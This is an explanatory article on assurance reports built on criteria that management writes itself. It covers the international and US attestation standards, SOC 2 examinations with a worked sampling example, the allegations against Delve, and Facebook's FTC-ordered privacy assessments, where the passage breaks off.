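# Third-party assurance reports when management sets the audit criteria

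## How an assurance report works and who writes its criteria

An assurance report gives an independent assessor's conclusion on whether something meets stated criteria. The best-known example is the audit of a company's annual accounts, where auditors check management's figures against accounting rules that an outside board wrote. Accountants also provide assurance on many other subjects, including information security, greenhouse gas emissions and compliance with contracts. US accountants have had a general standard for this wider work since 1986, and demand is growing. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023, 73% had obtained outside assurance over at least part of it, according to a count cited by staff of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) in the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

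People outside the company write the criteria for financial accounts. Newer subjects often have no outside benchmark, so the organisation under review supplies its own. It may write the controls (the policies, processes and technical measures meant to reduce a risk), the objectives that the controls serve, or both. Companies that develop advanced AI models are in this position with their safety frameworks, their published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models. A clean report then means that the organisation met a benchmark it chose itself. The report's value depends on what the accounting profession's rules require of such a benchmark.

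### The parties and the chain from subject matter to conclusion

Two sets of professional standards govern most of this work. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international set, whose general standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information. In the United States, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board writes a parallel set, whose sections carry the prefix AT-C. Section 105 covers the concepts common to all engagements, and section 205 covers examinations, which end in a full opinion. The American board based both sections on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016), so the two sets agree on most points of substance. Americans say "attestation engagement" where the international term is "assurance engagement".

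The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, still keeps an earlier American text, *AT Section 101, Attest Engagements*, in its rulebook. The text remains a useful guide to how American assessors should treat criteria that a client wrote.

An engagement involves three parties. The responsible party, usually an organisation's management, is responsible for what is being reviewed. The assessor, called the "practitioner" in the standards, is the independent person or firm that gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The intended users are the people the assessor expects to rely on the report, such as customers, investors or regulators. Under the IAASB's definition, the conclusion should raise the confidence of users other than the responsible party. The responsible party may itself hire the assessor, which the PCAOB's text lists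 as one of the ordinary arrangements.

Suppose a payroll company holds salary records for its customers and wants to show them that it controls former employees' access. The subject matter is the company's handling of staff accounts over one calendar year. The criterion is a rule that managers close a departing employee's account within 30 days. Management checks the year's departures against the rule and signs an assertion, a written statement that the company met the criterion. Management has to do its own checking because the PCAOB bars it from basing the assertion solely on the assessor's procedures. The assessor then collects evidence, perhaps by comparing personnel records with account logs, decides whether the assertion is free of material error, and writes a conclusion.

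An error here is what the IAASB calls a misstatement, a difference between the information presented and a proper evaluation of the subject matter under the criteria. If a dismissed clerk at the payroll company copied salary records on day 12 and lost access on day 29, the company's assertion about its 30-day rule would contain no misstatement.

Sometimes the assessor also does the measuring, which international standards call a direct engagement. The AICPA created section 206 for an American version, and the Journal of Accountancy reported that under it the responsible organisation does not have to spend resources evaluating itself. The assessor applies the criteria in these engagements but may not have written them.

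### What makes criteria suitable

An assessor who works under ISAE 3000 has to establish several preconditions before accepting an engagement. The subject matter must allow consistent evaluation, the assessor must expect to get the necessary evidence, the intended users must have access to the criteria, and the engagement must have a rational purpose. The criteria must also be suitable, and the IAASB gives that word five components:

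- Relevance: the criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions.
- Completeness: information prepared under the criteria omits no relevant factor that might reasonably affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different assessors who apply the criteria in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the resulting information is free from bias, as far as the circumstances require.
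- Understandability: the intended users can understand the resulting information.

The American list has four attributes: relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. Objectivity corresponds to neutrality in the international list, and measurability to reliability. Linford & Co, a US audit firm, names the same four attributes for the criteria that companies use to describe their systems for examinations under sections 105 and 205. The American and international definitions of completeness differ slightly. The PCAOB asks whether the criteria omit relevant factors that would alter a conclusion about the subject matter, while the IAASB asks whether they omit factors that would affect users' decisions.

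In practice, these lists mainly exclude vague criteria. The IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations and an individual's judgement of their own experience. The PCAOB tells assessors to avoid criteria so subjective that competent people could not ordinarily obtain materially similar results from them. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) tests laws and regulations by asking whether two materially different accounts of the same subject could both count as properly prepared under the rule. If so, the rule is probably too vague to use alone, and management has to write down how it interprets the rule and why.

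If the criteria are unsuitable, ISAE 3000 requires the assessor to first discuss the problem with whoever is hiring them. If the problem cannot be fixed, the assessor must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless law or regulation requires it. In that case, the assessor may not claim in the report to have followed the international standards. An assessor who discovers the problem during the engagement must consider withdrawing, and one who continues must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one. American practice has long had the same rule. The Journal of Accountancy's *A New Look at the Attestation Standards* (2001) told accountants to decline an engagement if the client's criteria failed the test of the four attributes.

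The parties cannot get around unsuitable criteria by choosing a lower level of assurance. The PCAOB considers it inappropriate to perform a review, which gives limited assurance, if the criteria are too vague for an examination. ICAEW also holds that the level of assurance has no bearing on whether criteria are suitable.

### When the organisation writes its own criteria

The IAASB lists many possible sources of criteria, including statutes, expert bodies, scholarly journals and benchmarks designed for a single engagement. The source determines where the burden of proof lies.

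Established criteria are those set by law or by a recognised body after due process, which usually includes a public consultation. An assessor may presume them suitable if they are relevant to what the users need to know and nothing suggests otherwise. The American rule is stronger for criteria from a body designated by the AICPA's council. The institute's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), a set of benchmarks for controls over matters such as security and privacy, describes these as suitable "by definition".

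Entity-developed criteria, written by the assessed organisation, get no such presumption, so the assessor has to test them against each of the required characteristics. Under ISAE 3000, specially designed criteria are unsuitable if they lead to information or an assurance report that misleads the intended users. The IAASB thinks it desirable that the users or the hiring party acknowledge in advance that the criteria suit the users' purposes. Without that acknowledgement, the assessor may need to do more work or disclose more. In judging whether the engagement has a rational purpose, the assessor may consider who selected the criteria and how much room for bias there is in applying them. The purpose is more likely to be rational if the users helped choose the criteria. Where criteria serve a special purpose, the report must alert readers to that and warn them that the information may not suit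 any other purpose.

These rules allow management to write its own criteria, and they imply little suspicion of the practice. The PCAOB assigns the choice of criteria to the responsible party or the client, regardless of who wrote them, and makes the client responsible for determining that they are appropriate for its purposes. ICAEW's examples show that the practice is ordinary. They include an internally developed code of conduct, an agreed number of committee meetings in a year and, for management processes, "process objectives set by the company".

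The line between established and entity-developed criteria is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. ICAEW holds that neither ISO/IEC 27001, the information security management standard, nor the COSO internal control framework is suitable for assurance by itself. An organisation first has to turn ISO/IEC 27001 into control objectives specific to its business. American guidance has been more relaxed. The Journal of Accountancy's 2001 article described the COSO criteria as suitable for evaluating controls over financial reporting. On ICAEW's view, a report can cite an international standard even though the controls are tested against objectives that management drafted.

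### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures

The same subject matter and criteria can support different kinds of engagement. American standards recognise three, which the Journal of Accountancy's *SSAE No. 19* lists as examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures. The IAASB's international standards classify only the first two as assurance. They exclude agreed-upon procedures because the accountant reports what specified checks found and gives no conclusion. They also exclude tax preparation and consulting.

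| | Reasonable assurance (US: examination) | Limited assurance (US: review) | Agreed-upon procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Enough to bring the risk of a wrong conclusion down to an acceptably low level | Less, and mostly from inquiries and analytical comparisons; the remaining risk is higher | Only the checks that the terms of the work specify |
| Wording | A positive opinion that the information follows the criteria in all material respects | Nothing came to the assessor's attention to suggest a material misstatement | A list of findings, without an opinion |
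| What a reader may conclude | After thorough work, an independent assessor believes the organisation met the criteria | After lighter work, an independent assessor noticed no material problem | These particular checks gave these particular results |

Limited and reasonable assurance differ mainly in how much work the assessor does. In a limited engagement, the assessor may select fewer items, rely on conversations with staff, and test controls little or not at all. The IAASB requires the report to state that the assurance obtained is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. It also does not accept a lack of evidence for a positive opinion as a reason to convert a reasonable assurance engagement into a limited one.

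Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the standards don't set a percentage for it. The IAASB defines it through "engagement risk", the risk that the assessor gives the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated. The assessor has to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level, using professional judgement to decide what is acceptable. The IAASB also cautions that evidence is usually persuasive rather than conclusive.

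An opinion on operating effectiveness addresses whether a control worked as designed throughout a stated period. Suppose a payroll company receives a clean opinion, with reasonable assurance, that its control for closing departing employees' accounts operated effectively from January to December. A customer can infer that an independent assessor tested the control, found enough evidence that it ran across the year, and considers any failures immaterial, but not that managers closed every account on time. The assessor could well regard two missed deadlines in 200 departures as immaterial and still give a clean opinion. The opinion also doesn't cover anything after December. ISAE 3000 requires the assessor to respond to facts that surface after the report's date and would have changed the report, but not to look for them.

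Assessors test controls for two purposes, which can cause confusion. In some reports, as in the payroll case, the subject is the operating effectiveness of the controls. In others, the subject is something else, such as a carbon emissions figure, and the assessor tests the controls behind it as part of the evidence. ISAE 3000 requires such tests in a reasonable assurance engagement if the assessor's plan relies on the controls working, or if other procedures cannot supply enough evidence. The emissions report gives no opinion on the controls. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed new sustainability information AT-C sections* (2026) describes draft American report wording for sustainability examinations that would make the assessor expressly disclaim an opinion on the controls, unless the report includes one.

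That draft is part of a wider American revision that would replace the current sections 105, 205 and 210 (on reviews). The Auditing Standards Board published its main proposal on February 26, 2026, and matching amendments to other sections on March 25, with comments due by June 30. The changes concern how assessors weigh evidence, assess risks and modify their reports. One stated aim is to correct the impression that reviews and examinations rely on different kinds of evidence. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026), AICPA staff explain that the two differ in how much evidence the assessor needs, and that inquiries alone are not enough even for a review.

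GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, supported the general approach in its comment letter but objected to some details. It feared that the proposed standard for reviews of sustainability information requires so much extra work that users may think they are getting more assurance than an ordinary review gives. GAO argued that if limited assurance is too little, an examination should be done instead. Under the proposed timetable, the board would issue the final text by June 30, 2027, for engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029. The existing sections apply until a final text takes effect.

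### Four questions about a control

People who ask whether an organisation's controls "passed" are usually asking several questions at once. The earlier example of the payroll company helps to separate them.

1. Description: is management's account of its system accurate? The company writes that its personnel office notifies managers of each departure and that managers then close the account. Does it really work that way?
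2. Design: could the control, if it runs as described, meet the stated objective? If the personnel office sends its notices only every two months, the control cannot meet a 30-day deadline, however diligent the managers are.
3. Operation: did the control work as designed throughout the period?
4. Adequacy: is the objective good enough? Should anyone who has left the company be able to open salary records for up to 30 days?

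ICAEW's guidance on reports about controls closely matches the first three items. It calls for criteria on whether the description is fair, whether the design of the controls suits the objectives, and, in reports that cover a period, whether the controls operated effectively. Design and operation are separate findings because staff can ignore a well-designed control, or follow a badly designed one perfectly for a year without achieving anything. Some reports don't cover operation, so an ordinary report covers at most three of the four questions.

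The assessor does not assess adequacy because the other three are measured against the control's stated objective, and an objective cannot be used to test itself. Design effectiveness, for example, means that a control would achieve its stated objective. Under the 2026 American proposal, too, an assessor examining the operating effectiveness of internal control would assess the risk attached to a control by reference to the underlying objective.

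An assurance report could in principle cover whether 30 days is good enough, but the assessor would need suitable criteria for "good enough". A professional's own sense that 30 days is too long would not qualify, since the IAASB does not accept an individual's judgement of their own experience as a criterion. The assessor needs an outside benchmark. ICAEW's examples include controls that an assessor judges against government guidance on bribery, or against objectives agreed between a service company and its customers. In such cases an outsider, or at least the other party to the contract, has had a say on adequacy beforehand. Where no such benchmark exists, an outside judgement of adequacy has to come from a different exercise, an adequacy review, as distinct from a compliance review, which checks whether an organisation follows its own rules.

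### Must an assessor reject a weak but clear objective?

The payroll company's 30-day rule is clear and measurable to the day, but a security specialist would probably call it lax. The standards give the assessor some grounds to reject such an objective, the strongest being the requirement that criteria be complete.

Under the IAASB's wording, criteria are incomplete if the resulting information omits relevant factors that might affect users' decisions. Customers choosing where to keep salary records would surely care that former employees can read them for four weeks. An assertion that "the company met its access objective", with a clean opinion, could lead them to a decision they would not otherwise make. The rule against specially designed criteria that mislead users also counts against the 30-day criterion, and the neutrality requirement perhaps does too, if management picked 30 days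 because it knew it could meet that limit.

The rest of the guidance mostly favours acceptance. Completeness concerns what the criteria leave out, and they include the 30-day figure. The intended users must be able to see the criteria, so a customer who reads them has the relevant fact. The American wording is even easier to satisfy, because if the subject matter is whether managers closed accounts within 30 days, no missing factor would alter the conclusion.

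The PCAOB also accepts that one subject can have several suitable sets of criteria. In its example, one company may measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases over three months. Each company is free to choose the measure on which it does better. ICAEW gives the example of a committee that has to meet an agreed number of times, but it doesn't specify a minimum number.

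So weakness alone does not make an objective unsuitable, and an assessor who accepts the 30-day rule breaks no requirement. The criteria become unsuitable when management's claim goes further than the objective. Suppose management asserts that the company "protects salary records from former employees" and offers the 30-day rule as the measure of protection. Four weeks of open access would then count as a success under the criteria, which omit something that would alter a conclusion about protection. That makes them unsuitable under both the American and the international wording, and the report would mislead. The assessor has to ask for a change and refuse if management makes none. But management can satisfy the assessor by either shortening the deadline or narrowing the claim, and all it loses by narrowing the claim is some appeal to customers.

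ISAE 3000 puts a modest limit on narrowing an engagement's scope. The IAASB writes that when an engagement covers only part of a larger subject, it "may be appropriate" for the assessor to consider whether that part meets the users' needs. Its example is a company that wants assurance on a few programmes with good environmental results while more significant programmes with worse results go unreported. The equivalent for the payroll company would be a report on departing employees that leaves out contractors, if contractors hold most of the accounts. The IAASB also leaves the weight of each characteristic of suitable criteria to professional judgement.

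Much then depends on who the users are. A bank's security team that negotiated the 30-day figure in a contract understands and accepts it. If only a limited group can properly understand the criteria, the PCAOB requires the assessor to restrict the report to that group. Readers of a report on a public website never saw the negotiation and may not open the page that lists the criteria. ISAE 3000 encourages the assessor to consider how likely such wider circulation is before accepting the work. Two careful assessors could expect different readers for the same 30-day rule and reach opposite decisions about whether to accept the work. If one refuses, there is no assurance report, and customers will not normally learn that the assessor thought the objective too weak.

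## Security reports on cloud companies: SOC 2

A company that holds other firms' data often has to produce a SOC 2 report before a customer will sign a contract. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports that the AICPA launched in 2011 for companies that run services for others, such as cloud hosts and payroll processors. Certified public accountants (CPAs) conduct the examinations under American attestation standards. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026), the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki explained that a SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance, the same level as an audit of annual accounts. She rejects the term "SOC 2 certified", which many companies use, because two companies' examinations can cover very different things.

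SOC 2 reports differ because each company under review decides most of what the AICPA's published criteria mean in its case.

### Who decides what

An AICPA committee maintains the trust services criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Almost every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. The company also defines the system that the report covers. According to AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus)* (2023), the criteria can apply to a whole organisation or to one subsidiary or division, so a company with five products can commission a report on just one.

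Each company largely sets the level of protection it must meet on the topics covered by the AICPA's SOC 2 criteria. For example, the criterion on software changes is that the company authorises, tests and approves them "to meet its objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the company's service commitments, which are the promises it makes to customers in contracts and public statements, and the system requirements that follow from them. A company that promises to repair critical flaws within 24 hours therefore has to meet a stricter test than one that promises "commercially reasonable" security.

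The company also picks the controls. The AICPA offers "points of focus", which are examples of what a good control might address. It revised them in 2022 but left the criteria themselves unchanged, and a company does not have to address every point of focus (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* therefore overstates the force of the revised points when it describes them as new control requirements, including one that nobody should approve or test their own software changes.

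Management has even more freedom in a SOC 1 report, which covers services that affect customers' own accounts. If a payroll company miscalculates wages, its customers' accounts will be wrong too, so the customers' auditors want evidence about the payroll controls. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* notes that SOC 1 reports on cloud accounting software often replace the testing auditors used to do on a customer's own systems. According to TXCPA's *Enhancing the Value of SOC Reports During a Pandemic* (2021), the scope depends on the services the company delivers and the risks they pose to users. Management normally writes the control objectives too, such as ensuring that only authorised changes to pay rates enter the system. The assessor has to judge whether those objectives are reasonable and has no AICPA list to compare them with.

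| | SOC 1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls relevant to customers' financial reporting | Controls over security and up to four other categories |
| Benchmark for the controls | Control objectives, normally written by management | AICPA criteria, read in light of the company's own commitments |
| System boundary | Management's choice | Management's choice |
| Controls | Management's choice | Management's choice |
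| Main readers | Customers and their financial auditors | Customers, business partners and others who know the system well enough |

### Inside a Type 2 report

Both SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers management's description of the system and the design of the controls, as of a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked effectively over a period, commonly six to twelve months. A company can get a Type 1 report soon after it writes its controls, before anyone knows whether staff follow them.

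A cloud company that stores patient records for medical clinics might commission a Type 2 report on security for a calendar year. The report opens with the assessor's opinion, although the assessor writes it last. Management's assertion follows, covering the description, design and operation of the controls. Colby (2020) explains in *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement* that management must also assert that the criteria are suitable.

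Management also writes the system description, which comes next. It covers the service and the software, people and procedures involved, the main commitments to customers, and any significant security incidents in the period. A careful customer checks what it leaves out. If the records company also runs a mobile app for patients and the description doesn't mention it, the rest of the report doesn't cover the app.

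The longest part of a SOC 2 report is usually a table that lists each criterion, the controls management matched to it, the assessor's tests and the results. For a control that requires a quarterly review of staff access, the assessor might obtain the records of two of the four reviews and check that the right manager completed them. If one review never took place, the assessor records an exception, then considers whether other controls covered the gap and whether the company still met the criterion. If it did not, the assessor qualifies the opinion, stating that the controls were effective except in that respect. Some companies respond to exceptions in a final section, which the assessor's opinion does not cover.

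Even a clean opinion depends on things the assessor did not test, which the report discloses in places that readers easily skip.

- **Carve-outs.** The records company probably rents its servers from a large cloud host. Under the "carve-out" method, management leaves the host's controls out of the description and lists the ones it assumes the host has in place, such as guards at the data centre. The customer needs the host's own SOC 2 report to check them, and that report may cover different months. Under the less common "inclusive" method, the assessor tests the host's controls too, and the host signs its own assertion.
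- **Controls left to the customer.** The records company may assume that each clinic tells it when a nurse leaves. If a clinic forgets, the nurse's account stays open and the company's controls have still worked as described. The assessor's opinion assumes that customers do their part.
- **Controls that had no occasion to operate.** The company may have a procedure for notifying clinics within 72 hours of a breach. If it had no breach in the year, the assessor can judge the design but has nothing to test. The report should state this, and a reader who sees only the clean opinion may wrongly credit the company with a working breach procedure.

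### What a clean sample supports

Assessors rarely check every instance of a control, so their opinions on operating effectiveness often rest on samples. Suppose the records company has a control over software releases. A scanner gives each new version a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the security flaws it detects, and a manager may approve the release only if the score is 80 or lower. The assessor picks 25 of the year's 400 releases at random and finds that each had a score of 80 or lower and an approval dated before the release.

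Let p be the share of all releases in which the control failed. A randomly chosen release is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With a sample of 25 releases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 11.3%. If the true rate were higher, the assessor would have drawn a sample with no failures less than one time in 20. The true rate may well be zero, but these 25 releases alone cannot rule out a rate of 10%.

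| Items tested, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean sample if the true failure rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 60% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 28% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 10% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 4.8% |

An assessor who finds no failures needs to test 59 items to bring the 95% upper bound on the failure rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. One failure among 25 items raises the bound from 11.3% to about 17.6%.

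The formula assumes a very large population. An exact calculation for 400 releases gives a slightly lower bound, with a clean sample of 25 still compatible with up to 43 failures. The correction matters more for small populations. If there were only 40 releases in the year, a clean sample of 25 would be compatible with at most two failures at the same confidence level.

Failures can also cluster in time. If the approving manager was on leave for two weeks and nobody else approved releases, about 4% of the year's releases went out without approval, assuming releases were evenly spread. A random sample of 25 would include none of them more than a third of the time.

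Three assumptions lie behind these figures:

1. The population is complete. If engineers push emergency fixes through a separate channel that doesn't appear in the list of 400, the sample reveals nothing about them, and emergency fixes are where people are most likely to skip an approval.
2. The selection is random. If the company chooses which 25 releases to show, or the assessor takes the most convenient ones, the formula no longer applies.
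3. The assessor reads each item correctly. A manager may have clicked "approve" without looking at the score, or someone may have created the record afterwards. An assessor who takes such records at face value will count failures as successes.

Besides testing samples, assessors interview staff, watch procedures and inspect system settings. If software blocks every release with a score above 80, the assessor may test the block once and then check that nobody could have changed the setting without permission. The sampling bound is therefore not the probability that the opinion is wrong, but it does show that a clean sample of 25 proves little without other evidence. Customers often cannot calculate the bound, because assessors generally have to disclose the sample size only for tests that found exceptions. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026)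 advises companies to ask about sampling before they hire a firm.

### A release approval that passes every test

Suppose the threshold is too high. Security specialists would say that a version scoring above 40 probably contains a flaw that would let an attacker read patient records. Management chose 80 because a lower limit would have delayed too many releases. The highest score that year was 74, so managers approved all 400 releases.

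All 25 tests passed, and the assessor's opinion that the control operated effectively is correct. Managers checked every score against the limit and approved only releases within it. But the control did not change the risk to patients, because every release that went out under it would have gone out anyway.

A larger sample would only measure more precisely how often staff followed the rule. Even if the assessor tested all 400 releases and knew the exact failure rate, the flawed versions would still be running on the company's servers.

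In principle, the assessor could catch the problem when giving an opinion on the control's design. The published criteria give the assessor more to judge the design against than a benchmark written entirely by the company would. One of them requires the company to identify and analyse risks to its objectives. If the company has identified scores above 40 as a risk, or has promised in its contracts that no version with a known serious flaw will go live, a limit of 80 is plainly inconsistent with that. A competent assessor should conclude that the control's design is unsuitable, and may have to qualify the opinion.

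But management also wrote the risk assessment and the contracts. Suppose the contracts promise only that "a manager reviews the security of each release before deployment", and the risk assessment describes scores below 80 as acceptable. The control then meets the commitment, and an assessor who objects can cite only a personal view of software risk. AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026) warns that controls written too broadly may be easy to pass but provide little assurance. The same is true of a precise control with a lenient threshold.

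A customer could still spot the weakness if the report stated the limit and explained the score. But the description often gives only a general sentence, such as "management approves releases in accordance with the release policy". The limit of 80 then appears only in an internal policy that the assessor has read but the customer hasn't seen.

### Template reports and the vendors behind them

Over the past few years, accountants have grown more worried that some SOC 2 assessors do not do their work properly.

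Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that help companies prepare for a SOC 2 examination. These tools can connect to a company's systems and collect evidence automatically, replacing the dozens of screenshots that staff once sent the assessor. Most vendors are not CPA firms and cannot sign an opinion, so some have built networks of accounting firms that do. Journal of Accountancy reports that these firms are often small, and that vendors' marketing sometimes promises results within weeks or even hours and alludes to thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, a large security assessment firm, said that any five reports from one kind of product are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it".

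O'Brien and the other accountants quoted in that article work for firms that compete with the high-volume providers and so have a commercial reason to complain, but their concerns are specific. A rushed assessor may rely too heavily on inquiry, taking the client's word where the standards call for further testing. A template also cannot reflect the risks of a particular company, so a records host for clinics and a maker of online games should not have the same risk assessment.

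An assessor may also come to depend on the vendor for business. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists contract terms that threaten an assessor's independence or ability to follow the standards. A vendor may supply most of the assessor's clients, fix a deadline, set the examination fee as part of a package, or charge the assessor for access to evidence. Some contracts forbid the assessor and the vendor from disparaging each other, which could stop the assessor from telling the client that the vendor's tool is faulty. An assessor who cannot reduce such threats to an acceptable level has to refuse the work.

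Most state boards of accountancy allow only licensed CPA firms to perform SOC 2 engagements. Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* describes an AICPA alert that some vendors' websites listed auditors who did not appear to be licensed.

### The accusations against Delve

The best-known dispute involves Delve, a start-up that sold AI software for compliance work and reached a valuation of $300 million. In *Delve*, a long Substack post published in March 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company faked evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that then signed them without real work, and told clients that they were fully compliant when they had skipped major requirements. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), describes DeepDelver as a former client.

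TechInformed reported that Delve denied this on March 20, saying that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and that customers may bring their own auditor. Four days later, Delve offered customers free repeat audits and free security testing by independent specialists. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Delve attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates.

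No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the accusations. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, dropped the company, according to The Tech. Clients including the software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow announced that they were moving to rival platforms. These decisions show that customers and an investor lost confidence in Delve, which they could do without proof of fraud.

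The template defence explains part of the similarity between the reports. Any two SOC 2 reports on security will share pages of text, because the AICPA wrote the criteria and much of the opinion follows standard wording. Similar companies that use the same tool may also have similar controls. Templates would not explain identical test results or, if the accusations of fabrication are true, evidence of events that never took place. Outsiders cannot settle those accusations by comparing finished reports. They would need to see the assessors' working papers and the clients' systems.

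The dispute became linked to a malware incident at LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to AI models. LiteLLM's website had advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. The company announced a recertification in March and later published a new Type 2 report. According to LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, the company prepared the new report with Vanta, another compliance vendor, and an independent auditor validated it. The malware is weak evidence about the quality of the earlier report, since a company with a sound SOC 2 report can still be attacked.

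Nobody knows how common fabricated or defective reports are. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* says that practices like those alleged are probably not the norm, but that nobody can tell how widespread they are. It suggests that customers check which systems a report covers, how old the test period is, who did the work, and whether it is believable that dozens of companies had "zero incidents".

### The profession's reply

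The AICPA's public response has focused on its own members. In the worst cases, Pawlicki said, vendors "allegedly" promise clean opinions and draft boilerplate reports, which a CPA then signs without doing an examination. She did not name a company, and she said most firms do the work properly. She said licensed CPAs who sign such reports and are enrolled in peer review should expect reviewers to find deficiencies. Licensed CPAs outside the peer review programme, and unlicensed people who pose as CPAs, break state law when they sign fraudulent reports.

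Peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of the assessor's work, is the profession's main check on quality. Enrolled firms must undergo it once every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025). Customers can look up a firm's status in a public AICPA database (Plante Moran, *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters*, 2026).

Peer reviewers can miss template work if they open only one file. The examination may look plausible, and only a comparison with other files would show that the firm used the same tests and sample sizes for every client. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that the AICPA now tells reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a reviewer sees warning signs such as implausibly short timelines, the review team may select about five engagements from different partners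 and compare them with one another and with earlier years.

Engagements count as "nonconforming", meaning they do not follow professional standards in all material respects, if the assessor did not design the work around each client's risks and the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients as a result. The firm may then receive a deficiency in its peer review report and have to change its quality procedures or pay for outside checks of completed work. The AICPA also planned to contact review leaders early, starting June 1, 2026, whenever a scheduled review involved a firm with SOC 2 clients. It is considering a SOC Quality Center that would give participating firms a badge.

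Some accountants think their colleagues are too defensive about automation. Accounting Today's *SOC 2 reports reimagined* argues that SOC 2 work will keep getting faster and cheaper, and that auditors who avoid the new tools to keep the work "hard" lose the chance to offer clients something better. The AICPA objects to assessors who let a vendor's software replace their own judgement, not to automation itself. A tool that gathered all 400 release records could give an assessor better evidence than a sample of 25.

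The stricter reviews should help catch assessors who sign without testing, although a firm may issue many reports in the three years between reviews, and signatories outside the programme are never reviewed. The stricter reviews would not change the result for the clinics' records host, because a peer reviewer checks whether the assessor followed the attestation standards. An assessor who tested the release control against management's limit of 80 may have followed all of them.

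## Facebook's privacy assessments under the 2012 FTC order

Companies usually commission SOC 2 reports because their customers ask for them, but Facebook obtained a similar kind of report because a regulator ordered it to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. In a settlement that became final in 2012, Facebook agreed to have an outside professional assess its privacy programme at regular intervals for 20 years.

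The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments and gave Facebook a clean opinion for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. Campaigners later got PwC's reports through public-records requests, so outsiders can compare the opinion with the events, although the FTC blacked out the details of the tests.

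### What the FTC asked the assessor to certify

In Part IV of its *Decision and Order* (2012), docket C-4365, the FTC ordered Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" reasonably designed to address privacy risks in its products and to protect "covered information". That term includes names, email addresses, photos, locations and most other data about individual users.

Part V required the assessor to be independent and have at least three years' experience in privacy and data protection. Facebook selected the firm, and an FTC official could refuse it. The first assessment covered 180 days and went to the FTC. Facebook kept the later ones, each covering two years, and had to give them to the FTC within ten days of a request.

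Each assessment had to do four things:

- list Facebook's privacy controls;
- explain why they suited the company's size and activities and the sensitivity of the data;
- explain how they met or exceeded the protections in Part IV;
- certify that they worked with "sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of keeping covered information private, and had done so throughout the period.

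In the certificate, "reasonable assurance" describes the controls rather than the assessor's confidence in the opinion. The assessor certifies that staff followed the controls and that the controls make it highly likely that users' data is protected. But the FTC did not define "sufficient effectiveness", and it left the methods to "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession". Facebook supplied the criteria itself.

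### How Facebook's list became the criteria

PwC worked under the AICPA's attestation standards. In the first report, which Facebook (2013) sent to the FTC, PwC gave its opinion on management's assertion that the company had a comprehensive privacy programme "based on Company-specific criteria". Management set out those criteria in nine statements lettered A to I. Facebook called each one an "assertion", but they served as the benchmarks for the assessment.

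| What the FTC required in Part IV | Facebook's criteria |
|---|---|
| Staff responsible for the programme | A, nearly word for word |
| An assessment of foreseeable privacy risks | B, nearly word for word |
| Reasonable controls to address those risks, with regular testing | C to G, in Facebook's choice of words: staff awareness; notice, choice, consent, collection and access; use, retention, deletion and quality; security; third-party developers |
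| Careful selection of service providers, with privacy terms in their contracts | H, nearly word for word |
| Adjustment of the programme as circumstances change | I, close to the FTC's wording |

The FTC wrote part of the criteria. Its wording mostly concerns having a process, such as a risk assessment, while Facebook decided what "reasonable controls" should achieve.

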